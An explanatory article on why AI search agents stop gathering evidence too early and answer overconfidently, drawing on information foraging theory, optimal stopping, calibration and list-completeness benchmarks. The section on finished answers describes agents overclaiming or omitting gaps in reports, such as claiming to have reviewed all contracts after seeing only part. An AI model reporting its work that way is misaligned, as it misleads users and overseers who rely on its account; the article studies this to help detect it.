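# Premature Stopping and Overconfidence in AI Agents That Act on Incomplete Evidence

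## How a search agent gathers evidence and decides to answer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it answers. Most actions are calls to tools, such as a web search, a file read or a database query. People use agents to review code, check contracts, survey research and answer questions that a model cannot answer from memory. In each of these tasks, the agent must decide when to stop looking. Stopping too late wastes time and money on searches that change nothing, while an agent that stops too early answers from part of the evidence, often in the same tone it would use if it had seen everything.

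Deciding whether there is enough evidence to answer is hard because the model seldom sees the sources themselves. Other software runs the tools and turns their results into text, and it may shorten them, summarise them or keep only the top-ranked ones, so the model may be deciding from incomplete material.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a company keeps 250 supplier contracts in a database. A manager asks an agent to list every contract with an automatic renewal clause, which extends the contract for another term unless one side cancels in time. Thirty contracts have this clause, but neither the manager nor the agent knows that number.

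The harness is the software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the external system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. Two agents built on the same model can therefore work from different evidence.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt contains the manager's question, some standing instructions and a description of each tool. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model then responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). In the contract case, the model requests a database query for all supplier contracts, with their renewal terms.

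The harness runs the query. All 250 records match, but the tool returns at most 100 at a time. Such caps are common. Rillet's *Lists all contracts*, a documentation page for a business database, sets a maximum of 100 rows per page and a default of 25. To get the next page, the caller sends back a marker called a cursor. Xemplo's *Pagination in Search APIs* describes the same cap of 100 and puts the total number of matching records in a separate value, X-Total-Count. Whoever connects such a tool to an agent must decide whether to pass the cursor and the total to the model along with the records. If the harness forwards only the records, the model receives 100 contracts and no indication that another 150 match.

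Next the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows with each pass, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the harness summarises older history as the conversation nears that limit. By the fortieth pass, a contract that the model received in full on the first may be reduced to half a line of summary.

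The model could now request the next 100 records, but in this run it finds 12 contracts with the clause among the 100 it has and sends the manager a list of them. That message ends the run. Bolin and Anthropic both say that the loop stops at the first response that contains no tool call. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a six-phase loop in which the "decide" phase routes the model's output either to a tool or to final delivery. None of these basic loops has a phase that checks whether the evidence covers the question. The stopping rule, the condition under which a searcher stops gathering evidence and acts, is mostly implicit. It consists of whatever leads the model to produce an answer instead of another tool call.

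A run can also end because it hits a limit set by the developer. Anthropic's software lets developers cap the number of turns or the money spent. A run that hits the cap returns an error instead of a final answer, so this kind of stop is at least easy to notice.

### Three faults behind one wrong answer

The manager now has a list of 12 contracts where the correct list has 30. Quite different runs could have produced it.

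In the run just described, the evidence never reached the model because the tool truncated its output. Truncation means cutting a tool's output to a fixed length, in characters, lines or records, with or without telling the model. A harness can also truncate, by cutting off the text a tool returns after a set number of characters. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes how evidence can be lost at each step from what the tool produces, to what the harness delivers, to what the agent acts on and retains, to what it passes to the part of the system that writes the verdict. In the paper's example of a loss near the end of that path, a helper agent works something out but never passes it on. The part that writes the verdict then receives nothing, just as it would if the search had found nothing.

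Suppose instead that the output had ended with a line stating that it showed records 1 to 100 of 250, and the model had still treated the list as complete. That would be a judgment fault, because the agent received the evidence and misread it. The same fault can occur even when the agent receives all 250 contracts. It might overlook 18 of them because the clause appears under the heading "Term" and never uses the word "renewal".

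The agent may instead read everything correctly. It writes in its working notes that 150 contracts remain and that the clause has appeared in about one contract in eight, but its next output is the final answer. This is a stopping fault, because the agent judged the evidence correctly but did not act on that judgment.

Each fault calls for a different repair. Improving how the model reads results will not recover records that never reach it, and delivering every record will not help an agent that stops when another page is available. The answer alone does not show which fault occurred. An investigator can detect a delivery fault by comparing what the tool produced with what the harness passed on. To separate faults of judgment from faults of stopping, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, copy the conversation after each result and ask the model, on the copy,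 whether that result was useful or useless. The agent never sees the copy, so the question cannot affect the run. On another copy, they ask how likely the agent is to succeed if it continues and if it answers immediately. Then they record what the agent does.

The question about probabilities is included because an agent can correctly judge everything it has read and still be wrong about what further reading would bring. That wrong expectation leads it to stop at the wrong time, and an investigator who recorded only its judgments of past results would miss the cause.

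Delivery and judgment can also be hard to separate. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors in acquiring evidence from errors that persist after the agent has opened a document, but cautions that titles and snippets in a result list can reveal part of a document's content before the agent opens it. If an agent misjudges a contract from its title and skips it, that error in judgment also keeps the agent from receiving the rest of the evidence.

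### Too early and too late

Premature stopping means ending a search while more searching is still worth the effort. In the contract case, two more calls, a small effort by almost any standard, would have brought in the remaining 150 records and the 18 missing contracts. Over-search is the opposite error, continuing a search after it has stopped being worth the effort. Once the agent has all 250 records, a fourth query with fresh wording can only return contracts it already has. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how an agent may make either error, quitting because it underestimates the value of more information or carrying on when no useful evidence is left.

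Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measure over-search across many questions at once. They identify it as the region where extra searches keep using more resources but the share of correct outcomes has almost stopped rising. They don't judge single runs because a model can be right for the wrong reasons, or can switch from a right answer to a wrong one and back as new results come in. They measure resource use in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and count each search call as equivalent to 500 generated tokens. They also include questions that have no answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't been played yet. The correct outcome for these questions is to decline to answer, and even a first search may be unnecessary.

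Whether an agent stopped too early or searched too much depends on what the answer is for. If the manager had wanted one sample of the clause to show a lawyer, stopping after the first 100 records would have been correct, and fetching the other 150 would have been over-search. A stop can also be premature but reasonable. If the harness removed every sign of the missing records, the agent had little reason to think further search was worthwhile, even though it was.

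### What 80% confidence means

An agent may state how likely its answer is to be correct, unprompted or when asked. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p.

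Suppose the agent answers 100 questions about contracts and states 80% confidence each time. If 80 answers are right, it is well calibrated. If 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident by 10. One wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show whether the agent is well calibrated, since a well-calibrated agent gets one in five of those wrong.

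The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If the overconfident agent gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 60 right, the error over all 200 answers would be ½ × |0.60 − 0.80| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

A well-calibrated confidence figure is not necessarily useful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated. An agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figure does not help the manager choose which answers to recheck.

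When an agent answers with a list, it claims both that the items belong on the list and that none are missing. It may be justified in being 99% confident that 12 contracts contain a clause, but have almost no grounds for confidence that they are the only ones. A single confidence figure for the whole answer doesn't show which claim it refers to, and the reader will probably assume it covers both.

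### Complete lists and single answers

For some questions, an agent can tell when to stop searching. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test set for web-browsing agents, consists of questions with one short answer that is hard to find by direct search but easy to verify. Until the agent has a candidate answer that satisfies every condition in the question, it clearly has more to find. Once it has one, further search adds little.

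A request for every item works differently from a request for a single fact. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of such requests, that the agent must decide when the search is complete without any explicit signal, so it must distinguish "not found yet" from "does not exist". An agent that finds a twelfth contract can't tell from it whether there is a thirteenth. An unfinished list also looks like an answer, whereas half of a single fact usually does not.

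Cutting the list off after the first 100 of the 250 contracts is much more likely to cause a wrong answer when the user asks for every contract containing a clause than when the user asks about one contract. If the contracts are in random order, any particular one has a 40% chance of being in the first 100. If five contain the clause, the chance that all five are in the first 100 is about 1%. If 30 contain it, the chance that all 30 are there is below one in a trillion.

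How much that matters depends on the scoring. Gupta and colleagues use precision, the share of listed items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the agent listed. The manager's list has a precision of 12/12 and a recall of 12/30, or 0.4. Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 0.57. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, and a single omission fails the whole task. The items in its tasks are easy to look up individually but hard to collect in full.

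Readers can tell how long some lists should be. One of Wong and colleagues' examples asks for the admission requirements of the Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. Each group has eight universities, so a table with 15 rows is clearly incomplete. Another example asks for every concert that Taylor Swift gave on tour between January 2010 and May 2025. The correct table has 533 rows, but few readers would notice if it had 480. The contract question is like the concert example, because readers don't know how many items to expect.

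### Why the finished answer hides the gap

Every entry in the manager's list is correct, so a careful colleague could open all 12 contracts, find the clause in each and approve the work. A reviewer can't find items missing from an answer without repeating the search.

The wording around the list could help the manager tell whether the search was finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) looks at agents that did not open every file they had to review, and sorts their final reports by what the reports disclose. Applied to the contracts, "I checked the first 100 records and there may be more" would be an admission. "Twelve contracts contain the clause" would be an omission, because it doesn't mention the gap. "I reviewed all supplier contracts, and twelve contain the clause" would be an explicit overclaim. The manager cannot tell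 an omission from an honest report of a finished search, because the sentence would be the same in both cases.

Smyth and colleagues get around this by comparing the report with the transcript, which records every tool call and its result. That works when the transcript shows the gap, as it would if it contained the line about records 1 to 100 of 250. It fails when the transcript contains no sign of a delivery fault. Sehgal and colleagues observe that a run log records what a tool delivered, not what it produced. The manager's transcript would show a query for all supplier contracts, followed by 100 contracts. Under Smyth and colleagues' definition, an overclaim must contradict evidence in the agent's own context, so "I reviewed all supplier contracts" would not count as one. Someone would have to count the contracts in the database to discover that 150 were missing.

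## When to leave a source, according to information foraging theory

The agent in the contract example left the database after the first 100 records. To judge whether it left too early, we need a standard for how long to keep searching a source. Ecologists developed one for foraging animals in the 1970s. A bird eating berries finds each one more slowly as the bush empties, and at some point it does better to fly to a fresh bush, even though it eats nothing on the way. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) uses the same reasoning to model how people look for information.

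### Patches, scent and gain per unit of cost

Ecologists call a clump of food, such as a berry bush, a patch. In an information search, a patch can be a library, a website, a file or a list of search results. The searcher has to divide effort between working through the current patch and getting to the next one. The theory's central assumption is that people, like animals, adapt towards strategies that bring in the most value for the effort. Value means energy for an animal and information that helps with the task for a searcher, so the same document can be very useful to one person and useless to another.

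*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applies an early version of the theory to Scatter/Gather, a Xerox program that sorted a large document collection into groups and showed a few typical words and three sample titles for each. The paper treats each group as a patch and measures the number of relevant documents collected (the gain) and the time spent.

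A searcher has to guess what a patch contains before entering it, using cues such as titles and snippets, which are called information scent. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) write in *Information Farming* that strong scent makes people more likely to invest effort in a source, while weak scent may lead them to abandon it. Scent is separate from the effort needed to get in. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, varied the two independently in a study of 578 people choosing a film. They varied scent by showing either a poster alone or a poster with details such as year, genre and rating. They varied access effort by letting people see more by hovering over a film or making them click. An agent choosing which search result to open also relies on scent, and its harness determines how much scent it gets.

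The theory also covers which items are worth handling. A forager should rank items by profitability, meaning gain divided by handling time, and take a lower-ranked item only if its profitability is at least the average rate of gain from finding and handling only the better ones. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which a person with better things to read should ignore however much of it arrives. By the same logic, getting fifty weak search results instead of five doesn't make them more worth opening.

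### The marginal value theorem

The rule for leaving a patch comes from the ecologist Eric Charnov, who published it in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. In the simplest case, all patches are alike. Let g(t) be the total gain after t units of time in a patch, and let T be the travel time to the next one. Each round of travelling and foraging takes t + T and yields g(t), so the long-run rate of gain is

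R(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

The best stay is the t that makes R as large as possible. At that point the derivative of R is zero:

[g′(t)(t + T) − g(t)] / (t + T)² = 0, which gives g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T).

The left side of the last equation is the rate at which the patch is yielding now, and the right side is the average rate over the whole search, including travel. Staying raises the average while the current rate is above it and lowers the average once the current rate drops below it. When patches differ, the forager should leave each one when its current rate falls to the same overall average.

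Suppose that g(t) = G(1 − e^(−0.5t)), where G is everything the patch holds. The forager finds 39% of G in the first unit of time, 24% in the second and less in each one after that. Putting this curve into the theorem and simplifying gives

e^(0.5t) = 1 + 0.5(t + T),

which has to be solved numerically.

| Travel time T | Best stay t | Share of the patch found | Long-run rate of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
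| 0.1 | 0.6 | 26% | 0.37 G |
| 2 | 2.3 | 68% | 0.16 G |
| 6 | 3.5 | 83% | 0.09 G |

When travel between patches takes longer, the forager should stay longer in each one, because it has to gain more there to make up for the trip. Even with a travel time of 6, the best forager leaves 17% of the patch behind, so leaving part of a source unread is not in itself a sign of a mistake.

G cancels out of the equation, so doubling the richness of every patch does not change the best stay. Richness does matter when patches differ. With the average rate held at 0.16 G, the best stay is 3.7 units in a patch with twice the usual contents, 2.3 in a usual patch, and 0.9 in a patch with half the usual contents.

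Leaving too early and leaving too late both lower a forager's long-run rate, but not symmetrically. With a travel time of 2, always leaving after 1 unit, which is 1.3 units too soon, puts the rate about 17% below the best possible, and so does always staying for 5 units, which is 2.7 units too long. The ratio between these two errors is specific to this curve and travel time.

The best length of stay also depends on the order of the material. In Scatter/Gather, relevant and irrelevant titles were mixed at random within a group, so a user found relevant ones at a steady rate and the gain curve was a straight line. That rate never fell to the overall average, which includes travel time, so there was no reason to leave before the end. Pirolli and Card showed that sorting the titles by relevance would bend the curve, with most of the gain coming early. The user would then gain more per minute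 and should leave each group sooner. In the worked example, doubling the speed at which the user extracts the patch's contents (replacing 0.5 with 1) shortens the best stay from 2.3 units to 1.5.

The contracts resemble the unsorted titles. The renewal clause appeared in 12% of the first 100 records and in 12% of the remaining 150. The agent left before the database's yield had dropped, so according to the theorem it left too early. If the database had sorted the records by how closely they matched the word "renewal", leaving after the first page might have been reasonable for some purposes, but not for compiling a complete list.

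### How closely people follow the rule

People rarely explain why they stop searching in terms of rates. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, review interview studies and report that people mostly stop when what they have found feels "good enough". Time pressure, diminishing returns and repetition all contribute to this feeling.

In a 2007 experiment, Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe studied how people decide when to stop searching. They asked 115 students to search online for a television, a job and a map of the obscure Battle of Fallen Timbers, which the students then had to draw from memory. After each search the students explained why they had stopped, and the researchers matched the explanations to five stopping rules from earlier work. Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (2017),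 with updated tasks and 124 usable responses. The table gives the share of students using each rule, with the 2007 figure first.

| Rule | The searcher stops when… | Television | Job | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | every item on a list made beforehand is covered | 55%, 54% | 55%, 50% | 12%, 6% |
| Single criterion | one key point is settled | 16%, 24% | 12%, 17% | 3%, 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | the total gathered seems enough | 13%, 9% | 7%, 17% | 49%, 57% |
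| Representational stability | the overall picture stops changing | 9%, 7% | 3%, 6% | 20%, 19% |
| Difference threshold | new material adds nothing new | 0%, 6% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 11% |
| Other | | 8%, 0% | 23%, 8% | 10%, 2% |

The difference threshold comes closest to Charnov's rule, since it depends on how much the latest material adds. It accounted for only 9 of 345 stops in the 2007 study and 24 of 372 in the replication. Students who knew what they wanted mostly worked through a list, and those who did not mostly stopped when they vaguely felt they had enough. However, these are self-reports and were hard to classify. Gerhart and Windsor's three coders initially had an agreement score of only 0.396, where 1 is perfect. People might also respond to a falling rate of gain without being able to describe it.

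In 2015, Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues, in *Searching and Stopping*, used search logs to compare six computable stopping rules with the behaviour of 48 students, who each spent up to 20 minutes collecting relevant documents on each of two topics. For every query a student typed, they calculated how far down the results each rule would have gone and compared that with the student's last click. A frustration rule, under which a searcher leaves a result list after nine irrelevant results in total, matched best, with a mean squared error of 244. Always stopping at the thirteenth result gave an error of 250, and the rule based on foraging theory gave 277.

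None of the rules explained much of the variation in where students stopped. Their last clicks had a mean rank of 9.6 and a standard deviation of 15.8, and the best rule predicted them only slightly better than guessing the same depth for everyone. The foraging rule was also a crude version of Charnov's theorem. Under it, a searcher leaves a list when the gain per second falls below a fixed threshold, whereas the theorem sets the threshold at the average rate of gain, which differs from topic to topic. Maxwell and colleagues suspect that the fixed threshold and their way of calculating gain worsened the fit.

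A count of irrelevant results can also roughly measure a falling rate. If half the results in a list are relevant, five in a row will be irrelevant only 3% of the time. If a tenth are relevant, this will happen 59% of the time. Someone who leaves after five misses will therefore tend to stay in good lists and leave poor ones, without calculating anything. Balog and Zhai describe a similar rule from ecology, in which an animal leaves a patch when too much time has passed since its last catch. The success of frustration rules is stronger evidence against one way of programming the theorem than against the idea behind it.

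Stopping rules can also do better than people's own judgment. Maxwell and colleagues scored the documents that students marked as relevant, with up to two points for each. The students averaged 12.6 points. In a simulation using the same queries, they would have averaged 19.6 if they had left each list after five irrelevant results in a row. Under the foraging rule, they would have averaged only 6.8 at the threshold that best matched their clicks.

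Maxwell (2019), in *Modelling search and stopping in interactive information retrieval*, ran two more user studies and tested twelve stopping strategies. None stood out, though rules combining satisfaction with frustration did consistently well. People adapted their stopping to the situation. Maxwell's models also improved when the simulated searcher could glance at a results page and decide from its scent whether to enter it.

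### What a cut does to the gain curve

Charnov's rule depends on the forager seeing the patch's real rate of gain, and truncation makes that rate harder to see. The consequences described here are inferred from the theorem, not from experiments.

On the earlier curve with a travel time of 2, suppose a tool cuts off its output after one unit of reading. Just before the cut, useful material is arriving at 0.30 G per unit, almost twice the long-run average of 0.16 G. If the output contains no notice of the cut, the agent sees the rate fall to zero and moves on. It has applied the rule correctly, but to a curve distorted by the cut. It leaves 61% of the source unread, compared with 32% if it had stayed for the best length of time.

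Fetching the rest of a truncated source is often better than moving to a new one. If the other sources are intact, this holds as long as the extra call takes less than about half a unit, compared with 2 units for moving to a new source. An agent can make that comparison only if it knows there is more to fetch.

Truncating output also makes rich and poor sources look alike. If a tool stops at 100 records, a database of 100 contracts and one of 250 both return 100. An agent choosing which to go back to would have no reason to prefer the larger one, and each truncated output would lead it to underestimate how much sources contain.

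Output that has been cut off without notice can still show signs of it. When a source is sorted by relevance, relevant records normally become less frequent before the list runs out. In the contract case, the last 25 records would contain about three renewal clauses, the same as the first 25, and the output would end at exactly 100 records. A complete source can end that way too, so the pattern does not prove that anything is missing, but it does justify one more call to check.

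### Where the theory fits AI agents, and where it fails

An agent uses tokens, tool calls and context space when it searches. The theorem works just as well if t and T measure the use of these resources instead of time. Xie and colleagues convert search calls into tokens, which puts both on a common scale.

Switching is quick on that scale, because opening a new source takes one call, the same as fetching the next page of the current one. In the worked example, cutting the travel time to 0.1 reduces the best stay to 0.6 units, in which the forager finds only 26% of what each patch contains. An agent that skims the top of many sources may therefore be searching efficiently if the sources are interchangeable. They were not interchangeable in the case of the 18 missing contracts, which were in only one database.

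The theory accounts less well for context space. Unlike a bird, which leaves a bush behind when it flies off, an agent keeps what it has read in its prompt. Reading more of one source therefore leaves less room for the next, and the theorem has no term for this effect.

Charnov's forager also has to know both the rate in the current patch and the average rate elsewhere. Eliassen (2009) concludes that when food arrives at random, an animal needs learning or inherited expectations to know either rate. An agent may open only three or four sources in a run, too few for a reliable average, and it may never have used the database it is searching. Training could supply general expectations in place of inherited ones, and a training method called InForage draws directly on foraging theory.

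The theorem assumes a large supply of patches, but the contract agent had one database and no other source to move to. *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, by Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, also lists the lack of an explicit spatial layout among the theorem's limitations. Layout matters in a document search because a footnote in one file may lead straight to the file that settles the question.

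Another difficulty is that answers don't always improve gradually. Pirolli and Card counted relevant documents, which gives a smooth gain curve. With all-or-nothing scoring, as in *WideSearch*, only the last of 30 items adds any value. The rate of gain is zero until that item is found, so an agent that left whenever the rate fell below average would give up at the start. The same problem can arise when an agent is looking for a single fact, since nothing it finds before that fact may count.

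Some information doesn't come in visible patches. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) point out that a chatbot gives its user one continuous answer. They hypothesise that the user, unable to see the alternatives, has no sense of what they give up by staying with that answer. They also cite earlier work in which visually impaired people using screen readers, which read pages aloud, did not follow scent because of how the environment was designed. Both cases concern people, but an agent that receives a finished summary from a search tool is probably in much the same position, because it can't compare the sources that the summary left out.

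Azzopardi and Roegiest argue that generative AI is replacing foraging with something closer to farming, in which people grow the information they want through prompts instead of gathering it from many places. That may describe the person typing the prompt, but when a search agent handles the prompt, it still has to visit sources and leave them, so the agent now does the foraging.

The largest gap is that Charnov's theorem doesn't cover when to stop searching and answer. It maximises a long-run average over an endless series of patches, so it only covers when to move to another source. Pirolli and Card added a fixed deadline in a separate model, where the best strategy was to narrow down the groups of documents first and then collect titles from the best ones. Few agents have such a deadline, so they have to weigh another search against the answer they already have. Economists make this comparison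 using a reservation value, the quality of answer at which one more search is just worth the effort.

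## When one more search is worth its cost, according to optimal stopping theory

Suppose the manager now asks when one supplier's contract ends. The agent has found a date in an old email and can report it or keep opening files. Optimal stopping theory deals with such choices, where each further search uses time or other resources and the searcher must decide when to settle for the best result so far.

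### Pandora's problem and the reservation value

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each box costs c to open and holds an unknown reward X, drawn from a probability distribution she knows. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes. She pays for every box she opens but keeps only the largest reward she has found.

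The solution gives each closed box a single number, z. Suppose Pandora already holds a reward of z. Opening the box gains her X − z if X is larger, and nothing otherwise. The reservation value is the z at which this expected gain exactly equals the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

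For the agent, let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so that an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8. Suppose each unopened file has a 20% chance of containing a signed page that settles the end date, and opening a file costs 0.05. Then

0.2 × (1 − z) = 0.05, which gives z = 0.75.

Suppose opening a file costs 0.05 and has a 20% chance of giving the agent an answer worth 1. An agent whose current answer is worth 0.8 should stop, because the expected gain from one more file is 20% of 0.2, or 0.04, which is less than the cost. If its answer is worth only 0.5, the expected gain is 0.10, twice the cost, and the agent should open a file. If that file doesn't help, it should open another, because its answer is still worth 0.5. With plenty of files available, it will open five on average, at a total cost of 0.25, and finish with an answer worth 1, for a net value of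 0.75.

An agent using the marginal value theorem compares a source with the average yield of other sources, while an agent using Weitzman's rule compares the source with the answer it already has. Weitzman's rule therefore depends on how accurately the agent values that answer.

### How overconfidence ends a search early

Overconfidence alone is enough to cause premature stopping. Suppose the date in the email has a 50% chance of being right, but the agent believes the chance is 80%. Even if the agent knows the cost of checking a file and the odds of finding the signed page, and applies Weitzman's rule correctly, it stops too early and gives up 0.25.

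The table shows what other errors would lead to, assuming there are many files and the agent, once it starts searching, continues until it finds the signed page.

| Value the agent puts on its answer | Real value | What the agent does | What it should do | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | stops | search | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | searches | search | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | stops | stop | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | searches | stop | 0.05 |

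Overconfidence does harm here only when it raises the agent's estimate of its answer from below the reservation value to above it. A badly calibrated agent can therefore still stop at the right time, while a slightly overconfident one can stop too early if its answers tend to be worth just under 0.75. Underconfidence makes an agent search too long, as in the last row. With these files, stopping too early does more harm in the worst case, since an agent that stops with a worthless answer gives up 0.75, while one that keeps searching with a perfect answer wastes 0.25 on average.

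Misjudging the files has similar effects. If the agent estimates a 10% chance of finding the signed page when the true chance is 20%, it calculates a reservation value of 0.5 and accepts an answer worth 0.6. It makes the same mistake if it estimates the cost of opening a file at 0.10.

Sometimes the source really is worth less, because opening it reveals only part of what it holds. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, extend Pandora's problem to this case. By their formulas, the reservation value of a file in the example is 0.75 if opening it reveals everything and 0.15 if opening it reveals nothing. If a tool truncates files so that the agent sees the signed page, when there is one, only half the time, the reservation value is 0.5. An agent that knows this and has an answer worth 0.6 is right to stop, although it should keep searching if the files are complete.

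### Which source to open first

Reservation values also set the order of search, sometimes surprisingly. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which a searcher already holds a reward of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability ⅕ and otherwise nothing.

Opening a box is worthwhile here because the searcher can still take the 10 if the box is empty. A naive searcher would miss this and stop, because the boxes alone are worth only 6 and 2.6 on average after costs. Opening Box 1 and then stopping is worth 11 on average, and opening Box 2 and then stopping is worth 10.6, so a searcher who looks one step ahead would start with Box 1. Weitzman's rule correctly starts with Box 2, because its reservation value is 13 and Box 1's is 12. If the searcher can open the other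 box when the first is empty, starting with Box 2 is worth 11.4 on average and starting with Box 1 is worth 11.3.

A search agent may likewise do well to start with a source that probably won't help but would settle the question if it did. When every source offers the same prize, as the files do, the rule simplifies to opening the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

Weitzman points out that the rule can give the wrong order when the searcher may open only some of the boxes. If the searcher in the example could open only one more box, Box 1 would be the better choice. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) shows that the rule can also fail when boxes expire. An agent close to its limit on tool calls is in a similar position and may need to choose the safer source.

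### Adding up evidence with Wald's test

Pandora learns exactly what a box is worth when she opens it, but a document more often only shifts the odds between possible answers. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced a stopping rule for this situation, the sequential probability ratio test, which takes one observation at a time to decide between two hypotheses.

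Suppose the agent has to find out whether a competitor has bought the supplier. Each document has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that document if the sale took place divided by the probability of seeing it if there was no sale. A ratio of 3 means that the document is three times as likely if the sale took place. The agent adds up the logarithms of these ratios and keeps reading until the total reaches one of two thresholds:

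accept the sale at ln[(1 − β)/α], or reject it at ln[β/(1 − α)].

Here α is the acceptable chance of reporting a sale that didn't happen, and β is the acceptable chance of missing one that did. With both at 5%, the thresholds are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and −ln 19 ≈ −2.94.

A document with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds ln 3, or 1.10. Two such documents bring the total to 2.20, which is below the upper threshold, but a third brings it to 3.30, so the agent stops and reports the sale. If the agent started from even odds, the probability of a sale is now 27/28, or 96%. If a false report of a sale would be harmful and the manager wants α at 1%, the upper threshold rises to 4.55 and the agent needs five such documents.

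Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. Suppose each document independently points to the truth three times out of four, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 or ⅓. Wald's test then needs 5.6 documents on average and is wrong 3.6% of the time. A majority vote over a fixed number of documents needs 11 to be as accurate. Wald's test needs fewer because it stops after three documents if they agree and continues if they conflict.

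The sum is valid only if each document adds independent evidence. Suppose the three documents are copies of one news agency report. Given the first, the other two would have the same content whether or not the sale took place, so their likelihood ratios are 1. The correct total is 1.10, which gives a 75% probability of a sale. An agent that counts each copy as new evidence calculates a 96% probability, crosses the threshold and stops, but it will be wrong in one case out of four. To avoid this, it has to trace each document to its source, which is harder if the harness has cut off the line crediting the news agency.

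*TRACE* (2026), a scheme for deciding when a group of AI agents should end a discussion, bases its stopping conditions on Wald's test but acknowledges that the comparison depends on each turn contributing independent evidence. Agents that share a model and have read the same files are unlikely to meet that condition, so their agreement may be little more informative than one agent's opinion. The scheme also lets the group defer its decision when the available information can't settle the question, and report what evidence would help most. Under Wald's test, the group would have to keep collecting observations instead.

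### Guessing or verifying

An agent can also answer without checking. Weitzman's model rules this out because the searcher can only keep rewards from boxes she has opened. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) lets her take an unopened box and shows that both the best order for opening boxes and the best stopping rule may change.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested language models on a problem of this kind. Exactly one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. At each step, the agent can verify a box, which reveals whether the prize is inside, or commit to a box and end the game. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. In programming, the boxes might be possible causes of a bug, where verifying means running a test and committing means applying a fix.

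Let S be the set of boxes still in play and q the probability that the most likely one holds the prize. The value of playing optimally is

V(S) = max{ q, γ[q + (1 − q) V(S without that box)] }.

The first term is the value of guessing now. The second is the value of verifying the most likely box and continuing if it is empty. When only one box is left, V = 1, because the prize must be there.

Take three candidates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first turns out empty, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

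- With γ = 0.8, the remaining pair is worth max(0.75, 0.8) = 0.8. Verifying the first candidate is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.736, and guessing is worth 0.6, so the agent should verify.
- With γ = 0.6, the pair is worth max(0.75, 0.6) = 0.75. Verifying is worth 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.54, so the agent should guess.

The best choice changes at γ = 0.667. Ding and colleagues also give an inexact shortcut, which is to guess if q is greater than γ and otherwise verify. At γ = 0.65, an agent following the shortcut would verify, which is worth 0.585, even though guessing is worth 0.6.

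The researchers gave 100 three-box problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without the probabilities. They also tested it with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons in writing before it acts.

| Condition | Runs that matched the optimal strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no thinking | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, thinking | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no thinking | 20% | 0.436 |
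| Probabilities and thinking | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal strategy | 100% | 0.649 |

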